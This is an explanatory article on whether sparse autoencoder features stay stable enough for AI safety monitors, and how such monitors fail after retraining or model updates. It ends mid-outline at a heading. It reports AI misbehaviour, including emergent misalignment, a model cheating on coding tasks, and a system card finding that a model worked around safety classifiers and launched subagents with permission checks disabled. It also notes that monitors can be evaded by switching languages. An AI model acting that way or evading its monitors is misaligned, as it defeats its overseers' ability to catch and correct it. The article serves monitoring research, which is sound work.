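# Are sparse autoencoder features stable enough for long-lived safety monitors?

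## What is a monitor built on sparse features, and what must stay fixed for it to work?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can recognise, such as legal citations or sarcasm. Interpretability researchers developed SAEs to study what language models represent, but SAEs can also be used to build a safety monitor. Developers choose directions associated with dangerous content, and the monitor flags a conversation if they become active while the model runs. The monitor may have to work for a long time, while developers update the model and train newer SAEs for it. How long it stays usable depends on whether the chosen directions still exist and mean the same thing after each change.

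### From activations to a sparse code

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every layer, represents each token by an activation vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The individual entries, called neurons, are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the model encodes more features than its vectors have dimensions, so each feature gets a direction in the space instead of its own entry, and the directions overlap a little. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a hypothesis and not an established fact, since neurons can respond to mixed content even in a network with room for every feature.

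When there are more features than dimensions, the same activation vector can be split into features in more than one way. Suppose that in two dimensions the direction (1, 0) stands for chemistry, (0, 1) for weapons, and (0.6, 0.8) for bomb-making. The activation vector (3, 4) could then be either 3 units of chemistry plus 4 of weapons, or 5 units of bomb-making. SAE training favors the reading that uses fewer directions, which here is bomb-making.

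It does so in three steps. An encoder multiplies the activation vector $h$ by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives one raw score for each unit of the SAE. A sparsifying function $\sigma$ then sets nearly all of these scores to zero. A decoder multiplies each surviving score by that unit's own direction and adds up the results:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

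Each unit of the autoencoder is called a latent, and it has an encoder direction, a decoder direction and an activation on each token. The decoder directions together form the dictionary, and the list of activations, $z$, is the sparse code. A feature is the property of the input that people take a latent to represent. Dictionaries can be very large. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

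Nobody tells the SAE which features to find. Training only minimises a loss with two parts, the reconstruction error and a penalty on codes that are not sparse:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The common variants differ in how they obtain the sparsity.

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative scores to zero and penalises the sum of the activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used an SAE of this type to extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.
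- TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores on each token, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced for SAEs, passes a score through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and penalises the number of active latents.

Suppose the encoder in the toy case uses the same three directions as the decoder, with no bias. The vector (3, 4) then gets raw scores of 3, 4 and 5. ReLU alone would keep all three, and the decoder would return (6, 8), twice the input. TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only the 5 and returns (3, 4) exactly. An L1 penalty favours the same code, because the activations sum to 5 for bomb-making alone and 7 for the other reading.

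### The monitor as a rule

A monitor built on an SAE is a rule that uses sparse codes to decide whether to raise an alarm. The simplest rule checks one latent against a threshold, for example raising the alarm if $z_3 > 4$. A broader rule combines several latents into a weighted score, $s = \sum_j w_j z_j + b$, and raises the alarm if $s$ exceeds a threshold.

Published monitors have used both single latents and weighted groups of latents. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI used one latent out of 2.1 million, which they named "toxic persona", to tell misaligned versions of GPT-4o from aligned ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, then fitted a logistic regression on those.

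Most inputs have many tokens, so the rule also has to combine their scores. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, compared the latents active on the last token with each latent's maximum activation over the whole prompt. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) used a monitor that estimates, for every token and monitored layer, the probability that the model is exploiting a flaw in its objective instead of doing the task. The monitor averages these probabilities over tokens and layers and raises the alarm if the average is 0.5 or above.

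Two kinds of number describe how well a monitor works, and the difference between them matters a great deal after a model update. One kind is the operating point, which is the monitor's true-positive and false-positive rates at a given threshold. Suppose the toy monitor scores three harmful prompts at 5, 4.8 and 3, and four harmless ones at 3.5, 1, 0 and 0. With the threshold at 4, it catches two of the three harmful prompts and flags none of the harmless ones, so its true-positive rate is 67% and its false-positive rate is 0%. Lowering the threshold to 2 raises these rates to 100% and 25%.

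AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, so it does not depend on the threshold. Here the harmful prompt scores higher in eleven of the twelve harmful-harmless pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5.

### What the rule takes for granted

The rule "alarm if $z_3 > 4$" assumes that latent 3 is still the latent somebody chose. A monitor identifies latents by their positions in a list, not by descriptions, and it may use many of them. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, built a monitor that labels the topic of each token. One version reads 150 fixed latents out of 16,384 at each of ten layers, so 1,500 latents must all keep their positions.

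The monitor also depends on the latent firing on the same inputs as before. The builder measured the monitor's false-positive and true-positive rates on a test set, and those rates apply only while the firing pattern stays the same. The encoder and the sparsifying function, not the decoder direction, determine which inputs make the latent fire.

People or language models label a latent after training, by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. For "toxic persona", the OpenAI researchers inspected top-activating examples from a collection of web text and a collection of chats, partly by hand and partly with another model's help. Such a label describes the strongest activations and may fit weak ones poorly. A rule based on a single latent depends heavily on the label, which is often the reason for choosing that latent. A weighted group of latents depends less on labels, because its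 weights are fitted to labelled examples.

Finally, the scale on which the 4 is measured is a matter of convention. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that scaling the encoder down and the decoder up by the same factor gives identical reconstructions with smaller latent activations. Developers usually remove this freedom by giving every decoder direction length 1. Even then, the latent activations depend on the length of the model's own activation vectors, and an L1 penalty shrinks them. Wilhelm and colleagues standardise each latent before classifying, which puts the latents on a common scale but requires stored means and spreads that can go out of date.

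### One monitor, three changes

In the toy monitor with TopK and $k = 1$, latent 1 represents chemistry, latent 2 weapons, and latent 3 bomb-making. The alarm goes off if latent 3's activation exceeds 4. The harmful prompt (3, 4) gives latent 3 an activation of 5, so the alarm goes off.

Someone then retrains the dictionary with a new seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights. In this easy case, training finds the same three directions in a different order, so bomb-making is now latent 1, chemistry is latent 2 and weapons is latent 3. The prompt (3, 4) activates latent 1 at 5 and latent 3 at 0, and because the monitor still reads latent 3, no alarm sounds. A question about medieval swords, at (0, 5), activates latent 3 at 5 and triggers a false alarm. The bomb-making latent has kept its firing pattern, meaning and scale, and only its identity has changed. Repairing the monitor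 just requires finding the latent's new number.

A larger dictionary can also replace one latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Suppose the bomb-making latent splits into two: explosive chemistry at (0.8, 0.6), which keeps position 3, and device assembly at (0.352, 0.936), in a new position 4. Under the old dictionary, a prompt about mixing explosives at (4, 3) and a prompt about assembling a device at (1.76, 4.68) both activated latent 3 at 4.8. Under the new one, latent 3 activates at 5 on the mixing prompt and 0 on the assembly prompt, so the monitor still catches the first kind of request but completely misses the second. Latent 3 now fires on a narrower set of inputs, and its old label is too broad. A rule that uses both latents would fix this, but someone would first have to notice the split.

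In the third case, the dictionary stays the same and the model changes. An update shortens every activation vector at this layer to 70% of its former length. Latent 3 keeps its position, its meaning and its ranking of prompts, but the threshold of 4 no longer works. The three harmful prompts that scored 5, 4.8 and 3 now score 3.5, 3.36 and 2.1, so the monitor misses all of them. If the update instead lengthens the vectors by half, all three pass the threshold, but so does the harmless prompt that used to score 3.5. The AUROC is 0.92 throughout. Before the update, the monitor caught 67% of harmful prompts with no false alarms. Afterwards, it catches either none of them, or all of them while also flagging a quarter of harmless prompts.

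Some designs would escape this failure. Gao and colleagues scale every activation vector to length 1 before it enters the SAE, so a uniform stretch cancels out. JumpReLU is more exposed because each latent has its own fixed threshold. If the shrunken scores fall below that threshold, harmful and harmless prompts both score zero, and the ranking gets worse too. A real update is also unlikely to be a uniform stretch. It can rotate directions as well as lengthen them, and adjusting one threshold can't undo that.

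### Keeping a dictionary and training a new one

Reordering and splitting happen only when someone trains a new dictionary. The best-known result on SAE stability compares separately trained dictionaries, so it doesn't show that a monitor with a fixed dictionary will fail. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their seed shared just 30% of their latents.

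That result does not affect a monitor already in service, because an SAE with fixed weights is a fixed function. The same text in the same model produces the same activations, sparse code and alarm, even if another seed would have led to different latents. Mallagundla and Patel, for example, freeze both the language model and its SAEs in their topic monitor, and train only the small classifier on top.

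Seed dependence becomes a practical problem when the dictionary has to be retrained. Retraining is unavoidable if a successor model has activation vectors of a different length, because the old encoder cannot take them as input. After a milder update, the operator can keep the old dictionary and hope that it still fits. The OpenAI researchers did this when they trained an SAE on GPT-4o's pre-training data and applied it to fine-tuned versions of the model. Keeping monitors fixed through updates is common practice, according to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026). This avoids the seed problem, but *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that frozen monitors often lose accuracy after fine-tuning, though rarely after quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision.

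Seed dependence also matters, even if nothing is retrained, when somebody treats a latent as a fact about the model. A detector only has to fire on harmful inputs and stay off on harmless ones. Claiming that a model has no deception feature because none was found in the dictionary requires much stronger evidence, since a run with another seed might have produced one. Barez and colleagues warn of this sort of false confidence from partial coverage. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of what the model truly uses.

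### Finding the same latent in another dictionary

Anyone who retrains a dictionary, or measures how much two dictionaries agree, has to decide which latents correspond. A latent's position in the dictionary doesn't help, so researchers compare directions, usually by cosine similarity. For two vectors of length 1, this is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The directions for bomb-making, (0.6, 0.8), and explosive chemistry, (0.8, 0.6), have a cosine of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. High cosines are common by chance in two dimensions, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine close to 0.

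Suppose dictionaries A and B have three latents each, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in A with its closest latent in B. A1 and A2 both match B1, A3 matches B3, and B2 is left unmatched. One-to-one matching uses each latent only once and maximises the total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm does efficiently. Here it pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.10. Pairing A1 with B1, its closest latent, would leave A2 with a poor match and reduce the best possible total to 1.70.

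Every latent in A now has a partner, but a similarity of 0.40 is too low to count as a real match. Researchers call a latent shared only if its similarity passes a cut-off, usually 0.7. In the example, A1 and A2 are shared and A3 is an orphan, so the overlap is two thirds. Paulo and Belrose apply a stricter test, in which matching on encoder directions and matching on decoder directions must pick the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses decoder directions and nearest neighbours. Switching to Hungarian matching gave almost the same set of matched latents, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1, so the choice of algorithm seems to matter little in practice.

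The cut-off for counting two latents as shared is more arbitrary. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is much closer than two random directions in a high-dimensional space would typically be, but far from identical. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used exploratory analysis to choose cut-offs of 0.7 for SAEs trained on GPT-2 and 0.4 for SAEs trained on Gemma 2. A percentage of shared latents is therefore hard to interpret unless the cut-off is reported with it.

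A monitor's alarms depend on code consistency, which is whether matched latents fire on the same inputs. Cosines between decoder directions instead measure dictionary consistency, which is how closely the learned directions agree. In the split above, the old bomb-making latent has a cosine of 0.96 with each of its two successors, so any matching rule would count it as shared, but a monitor moved to either successor would miss half of the inputs it used to flag.

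## How well do sparse features detect unsafe behaviour before anything changes?

How much detection performance a monitor can lose in an update depends on how well it worked before, and on whether a simpler detector would have worked as well. OpenAI, Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire have documented uses of SAE latents for detection. Only Goodfire's detector runs on live traffic. OpenAI and Anthropic used SAE latents in audits, which examine a model at one point in time.

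### Two audits and a live filter

OpenAI found its "toxic persona" latent while studying emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and ranked all 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation rose. They then added the direction of each of the top 1,000 latents to the model's activations to see whether its answers became more malicious. The "toxic persona" latent had the strongest effect.

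In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, one sparse autoencoder latent separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. That test was lenient, because the researchers had picked the latent partly for its increased activation in many of the same misaligned models. Two other results are harder to attribute to selection. The latent's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, which also scored 0% on the misalignment test.

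These results are for classifying whole models, not conversations, because the score is the change in a latent's activation between two versions of a model. The researchers suggest that SAEs could help build an "early warning system", but they do not report running one. They also call their case a relatively straightforward audit, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, a model could grade it automatically, and the fine-tuning was brief.

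Anthropic describes its use of SAE features in its system cards, which report its tests of new models. In February 2026, it experimented with SAE features and other interpretability tools during the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, it trained an SAE on a snapshot of the model from post-training, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, lists features such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

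Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 discusses its analyses of model internals as part of the reliability of the alignment assessment, and covers the monitoring of internal use separately. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, that monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or launching subagents with permission checks disabled.

Auditors need a dictionary only until the audit ends. They can train a new SAE for the next model and interpret its latents from scratch, so a change in the dictionary only makes more work for them, but it can silently disable a live monitor.

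The example in live use detects personal data rather than dangerous behaviour. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the filter. Each message goes through Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs alongside the one answering the user. An SAE with 32,768 latents converts the activations at layer 12 into sparse codes. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) then uses these codes to label each token as one of the four kinds of personal data or as none.

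Because the filter reads Llama's activations, Rakuten can replace the model that answers users without affecting the filter. The drawback is that the filter works from the text alone. It can recognise a phone number, but if the main model were planning to deceive a user, Llama's activations would reveal it only if the text did.

### Sparse features against linear probes

The usual alternative to an SAE monitor is a linear probe, a linear classifier that people train with labelled examples directly on the activation vector:

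$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

An SAE probe converts $h$ into a sparse code and then classifies the code. The encoder computes the code from $h$ alone, so the code cannot contain information that $h$ lacks, and it usually contains less. An SAE can therefore help only by making the right rule easier to learn. Suppose one latent in a dictionary of 131,072 already represents the property. Identifying that latent takes 17 bits of information ($2^{17} = 131{,}072$), whereas a linear probe on $h$ has to fit several thousand weights. With few labelled examples, the SAE probe should do better, provided the dictionary has a suitable latent.

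Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. As a practitioner might, they trained several classifiers, kept the one with the best AUROC on validation data and evaluated it on test data. They first chose among five methods that work on raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks, then added SAE probes to the options. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should improve the test results.

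With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUROC fell slightly. SAEs also brought no meaningful improvement when the training set was cut to as few as two examples or when one class was as rare as 5%. With up to half of the training labels flipped, an SAE probe had no average advantage in a direct comparison with logistic regression.

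SAE probes also often performed worse on unfamiliar inputs. In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" in a sentence with an AUROC of 0.99. After the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not fire on the French phrase. A user could evade a monitor built on such a latent by switching languages.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, a post with a comparison on a task much closer to safety monitoring. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent in user prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are text meant to trick the model into complying. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but only made a harmless request about it, such as counting its words. The shifted test set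 used different datasets, new jailbreaks, and new harmless requests such as listing synonyms.

A linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single latents did much worse and could not fit the training data. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes with five or more latents came close to the linear probe on familiar data but lost more accuracy than it did on the shifted set, although the team had predicted the opposite.

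To find where the accuracy was lost, the team then trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{h}$ instead of the original $h$. Performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on the shifted set. The SAE had therefore discarded information that mattered considerably more for unfamiliar prompts than for prompts like the training examples. The post also cites work by Apollo Research on detecting deceptive behaviour, in which linear probes again beat SAE probes.

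Even with an AUROC of 0.999, the operator still has to choose a threshold, which determines the false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, a service with ten million harmless prompts a day would produce 10,000 false alarms daily.

The evidence is less clear for a more abstract property, whether a question is answerable from the information given. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate this. They selected latents and trained linear probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a standard set of passages with questions. On further SQuAD questions, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and the linear probes about 90%.

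The latents and the probe were both inconsistent on other kinds of question. Several latents and the probe did well on equations with a missing variable. On questions about whether the model knew a celebrity's age, a few latents did well but the probe did badly. The latents did badly on yes-or-no questions. Combining latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent elsewhere. Linear probes trained with different seeds pointed in very similar directions, so the labels seem to have largely determined the probe's direction.

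Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported results in favour of SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They used SAE latents from Gemma 2 models to detect jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text. For each input, they summed each latent's activation over all tokens, recorded a 1 if the sum exceeded 1 and a 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on these values. It had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) above 0.8 and often beat both a probe on the last token's activations and a classifier based on word counts. Classifiers trained on English toxic text also worked in other languages, though their performance dropped moderately.

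Goodfire's SAE probe also found more of the personal data in messages than probes on raw activations did. Rakuten could not use its customers' personal data for training, so Goodfire trained every classifier on synthetic messages and then tested it on real ones. The SAE probe's lead was largest on the real messages. A small language model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and did better when partial matches counted.

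### Why the results differ

The studies gave their classifiers very different inputs and rivals:

| Study | Latents used | Rival | Better on familiar data | On shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 16 or 128 | Five methods on raw activations | Raw activations, slightly | Raw activations often better |
| Smith and colleagues | 1 to 50 | Linear probe | Linear probe, by little from 5 latents up | Linear probe better |
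| Heindrich and colleagues | 1 or a small group | Linear probe | Linear probe | Varies by dataset |
| Gallifant and colleagues | All | Last-token probe, word counts | SAE features | Moderate loss in other languages |
| Goodfire | All | Probes on raw activations | SAE probe, except on English alone | SAE probe better |

SAE features performed best in the two studies that gave the classifier the whole sparse code. One reason may be that no single latent represents a property such as harmful intent. Smith and colleagues suggest that such a property may be a mixture of many concepts, or may depend on the judgement of whoever labelled the data. A few latents would then approximate it badly, and a classifier that uses all of them could do better. But a classifier that combines 32,768 latents is harder to understand than a rule that uses one.

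The choice of baseline probe matters at least as much. Gallifant and colleagues let the SAE classifier use every token but gave the baseline probe only the last one. Kantamneni and colleagues measured the effect of such a mismatch. When both sides used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use each latent's maximum over the whole prompt, their win rate rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the raw-activation side got a probe that learns which tokens to attend to and each side could choose between its one-token and many-token methods.

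This may also explain the slight advantage for SAE features that Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had reported for biological misuse. Their baseline took the maximum of each raw activation entry over the prompt, which works poorly because single entries rarely have a clear meaning. Kantamneni's team had been more hopeful in an earlier post, but in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they call their later results "substantially more negative". Goodfire's result does not depend on a weak baseline, because its comparison included attention probes that the company had tuned extensively.

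The number of labels has mattered less than the argument about 17 yes-or-no answers suggests, but their quality can matter. In a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, the combined vote of three language models differed from a quarter of the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fires on ungrammatical text and compared it with classifiers trained on the original labels. All had about the same overall accuracy, but on the sentences with wrong labels, the single latent beat a probe with 128 latents, which beat logistic regression. The SAE had learned this latent without labels, so the errors could affect only which latent was chosen. Goodfire also found its SAE probes more robust when it corrupted some of the training labels.

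On shifted data, either side has done better, depending on the shift. Goodfire gives several possible reasons why its case differs from earlier ones. The gap between synthetic and real messages may be larger than the shifts in other studies, and much of the text was Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. The task required a decision for each token, whereas the earlier studies classified whole prompts. Goodfire's dictionary also had only 8 latents per activation dimension, while earlier work mostly had 32. The company expects larger dictionaries to split features more finely, which makes a classifier with little training data more likely to pick a latent that is too narrow.

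Heindrich and colleagues found evidence of a related problem. At one layer, the dictionary contained good latents for the celebrity questions and the equations, but the search on SQuAD had selected different ones. An SAE monitor can therefore perform poorly because its builders chose the wrong latent, even when the dictionary contains a good one.

Despite Goodfire's result, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview with Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell, lists personal data, hallucination and harmful intent as tasks where SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations. The DeepMind comparison is the most relevant evidence for a monitor of harmful prompts on a fixed model, and in that comparison the linear probe was simpler and more accurate.

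### Readable alarms

An SAE monitor can still be worth having if it is easier to understand. Its score is a sum of terms $w_j z_j$, one for each active latent, and each latent has a label. If "security bypass" contributes 3 and "rootkit/backdoor" 0.5 to an alarm's score of 3.5, a reviewer knows what to look for in the conversation. A linear probe's score is also a sum, but over thousands of activation entries that mean little individually.

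Readable features also let builders inspect a monitor before they deploy it. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of their best latents for detecting harmful prompts simply responded to question marks. All the questions in their data were harmless, and all the harmful examples were instructions. They cleaned the data before training the final probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score.

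Builders can also edit the rule by removing less relevant latents. Kantamneni and colleagues had one language model label the eight strongest latents for a task and another rank them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for the "living room" task and by 0.052 for a logical entailment task, far less than the shift had lowered it.

Labels can also mislead. In the same study, a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". A reviewer who saw that label next to an alarm would look for the wrong thing.

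Inspection is also possible without an SAE. Another latent in the study separated human from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82, apparently by responding to punctuation, since the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. When an ordinary logistic regression probe was run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also scored highest on punctuation. The SAE's advantage here is partly convenience, because public websites already describe its latents. It also breaks a decision into several features, while a probe offers only one direction to interpret.

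### Behaviour that nobody has labelled

A linear probe needs examples of the behaviour it detects, but an SAE learns its dictionary without them, so it can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for. The OpenAI researchers tested this without their misalignment prompts, ranking latents only by how much their activations changed on the fine-tuning data. The "toxic persona" latent and three latents for sarcasm were among the top 100 of 2.1 million. Someone reading the texts that most strongly activate those 100 latents could plausibly have guessed what had gone wrong with the model.

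That is a strong result for discovery, but to confirm which latents caused the misbehaviour, the researchers still used prompts that they knew would elicit it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* leaves open how well this confirmation would work without such prompts. Smith and colleagues also see SAEs as useful for discovery. After its results, their team gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool for investigating puzzling behaviour in models and faults in datasets. Barez and colleagues point out that it is still unclear whether current methods of this kind are sufficient for the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

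Discovery also requires less stability from a latent than monitoring does. Once a latent has led people to a new kind of misbehaviour, they can collect examples, label them and train a linear probe, and they no longer need the latent. This works only for behaviour that someone has already found. To find other new kinds of misbehaviour, people have to search the dictionary of each new model, and they can find only what that dictionary contains.

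## Does theory say that two training runs should find the same dictionary?

A dictionary could reflect the model and its data, or chance in one training run. Before anyone trained SAEs on language models, signal processing researchers studied this question for sparse coding and found conditions under which the data allow only one dictionary. SAEs trained on language models don't meet several of these conditions. A more important problem for monitors, according to recent theory, is that two runs can learn the same dictionary and still assign different sparse codes to the same input.

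### What the data can determine

Dictionary learning assumes that every activation vector is a sum of a few directions from one unknown dictionary. If the columns of a matrix $A$ are the $m$ true directions, then sample $i$ is

$$h_i = A x_i$$

where the code $x_i$ is $k$-sparse, meaning that at most $k$ of its $m$ entries differ from zero. An algorithm receives only the vectors $h_i$ and has to find a dictionary $B$ and $k$-sparse codes that reproduce them.

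Strictly speaking, the answer is never unique. Take any matrix $P$ that reorders the latents and any diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ that rescales them, possibly with a change of sign. Then

$$A x = (A \Lambda^{-1} P^\top)(P \Lambda x)$$

so the reordered and rescaled dictionary fits every sample as well as the original. In most SAEs, unit-length decoder directions settle the scale and positive activations settle the sign. The order stays arbitrary, which is why the toy monitor lost its latent after a retraining that changed nothing else. Identifiability means that the data determine everything except order, sign and scale.

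### The spark condition

Uniqueness has to start with the codes. If two different $k$-sparse codes produce the same activation vector, no amount of data can show which one is right. The spark condition rules this out:

$$A x = A x' \;\Rightarrow\; x = x' \quad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } x, x'$$

The difference between two $k$-sparse codes has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, so the condition holds exactly when every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent.

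The toy dictionary of chemistry (1, 0), weapons (0, 1) and bomb-making (0.6, 0.8) satisfies the condition for $k = 1$, because no two of its directions are parallel. It fails the condition for $k = 2$, because the vector (3, 4) can be written either as 5 times bomb-making or as 3 times chemistry plus 4 times weapons.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, note that almost every dictionary satisfies the condition if the activation vectors have at least $2k$ dimensions. With 40 active latents, that is 80 dimensions, and language model activations have far more. But checking whether a particular dictionary satisfies the condition is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

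The condition is also all-or-nothing. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.999 are still linearly independent, but a little noise would make them impossible to tell apart.

### From unique codes to a unique dictionary

Hillar and Sommer proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) that the spark condition and enough varied data also make the dictionary unique. They constructed a single set of $N = k\binom{m}{k}^2$ codes that can be used with every dictionary $A$ satisfying the condition. If another dictionary of $m$ directions reproduces the resulting data with $k$-sparse codes, it must equal $A$ up to order and scale, and its codes must match too. The other dictionary doesn't have to meet any further conditions, and any algorithm may have found it.

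The smallest interesting case, where $A$ has three independent directions and two are active at a time, shows how the proof works. Each pair of directions spans a plane, so there are three planes. Suppose each plane contains six samples, any two of which span it. The rival dictionary $B$ also has only three pairs, so at least two of the six samples on each plane must use the same rival pair. Those two samples span the plane, so the rival pair spans it too. Every plane of $A$ is therefore also a plane of $B$.

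The planes then determine the individual directions. The plane through directions 1 and 2 meets the plane through directions 1 and 3 along direction 1. The matching planes of $B$ must meet along the same line, which is one of $B$'s directions. For larger $k$, Hillar and Sommer repeat this intersection step until single directions remain.

Their theorem assumes perfect reconstruction. Garfinkle and Hillar extended it to noisy data and showed that the error in the directions grows no faster than the noise. If the two dictionaries' reconstructions of each sample differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, then

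$$\|A_j - (BP\Lambda)_j\| \le C_1 \varepsilon$$

for every direction $j$. The constant $C_1$ is larger when the subspaces spanned by different groups of latents lie close together or the samples vary little. With one active latent per sample, it is simply 1 divided by the smallest activation. If every activation is at least 2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, no direction is off by more than 0.05.

The bound for the codes is less forgiving:

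$$\|x - \Lambda^{-1}P^\top \bar{x}\|_1 \le \frac{1 + C_1\|x\|_1}{L - C_1\varepsilon}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the rival code, and $L$ measures how far any $2k$ directions are from being linearly dependent. The bound on the codes grows without limit as $C_1\varepsilon$ approaches $L$. The bound on the directions requires only that pairs of directions are well separated, so it can still hold when there is too much noise to guarantee anything about the codes.

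### How much data is enough

Garfinkle and Hillar also reduced the number of latent combinations that the data must cover. Hillar and Sommer's construction uses every set of $k$ latents. The newer theorem needs only a collection in which the sets containing any given latent have nothing else in common. Arranging 16 latents in a ring and taking each run of three neighbours gives 16 such sets, out of 560 possible triples. The number of samples that suffices is

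$$N = m(k-1)\binom{m}{k} + m$$

For $m = 16$ and $k = 3$, this is $16 \times 2 \times 560 + 16 = 17{,}936$, or 1,121 samples for each of the 16 triples. The other bounds in the table are Hillar and Sommer's and apply to data without noise.

| Guarantee | Sufficient samples | $m=16$, $k=3$ | $m=16{,}384$, $k=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of codes for every dictionary with the spark condition | $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ | 940,800 | over $10^{362}$ |
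| Given dictionary, $k+1$ random codes for each set of latents | $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ | 2,240 | over $10^{182}$ |
| Given dictionary, fully random codes, 1% risk of failure | $100(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ | 224,000 | over $10^{184}$ |
| Noisy data, chosen sets of latents | $m(k-1)\binom{m}{k}+m$ | 17,936 | over $10^{186}$ |

The last column describes an SAE of ordinary size. Researchers train such SAEs on hundreds of millions of tokens, and no conceivable dataset would reach $10^{186}$ samples.

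These sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary, so two SAEs trained on less data may still agree. They are large because the proof has to cover the worst case, in which a rival dictionary's codes are spread over every available combination of latents. In Garfinkle and Hillar's simulations of small cases, recovery became almost certain once the sample size passed a small fraction of the bound. How many samples are necessary remains an open problem. For SAEs on language models, the theorem guarantees neither agreement nor disagreement.

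### A dictionary with too many latents

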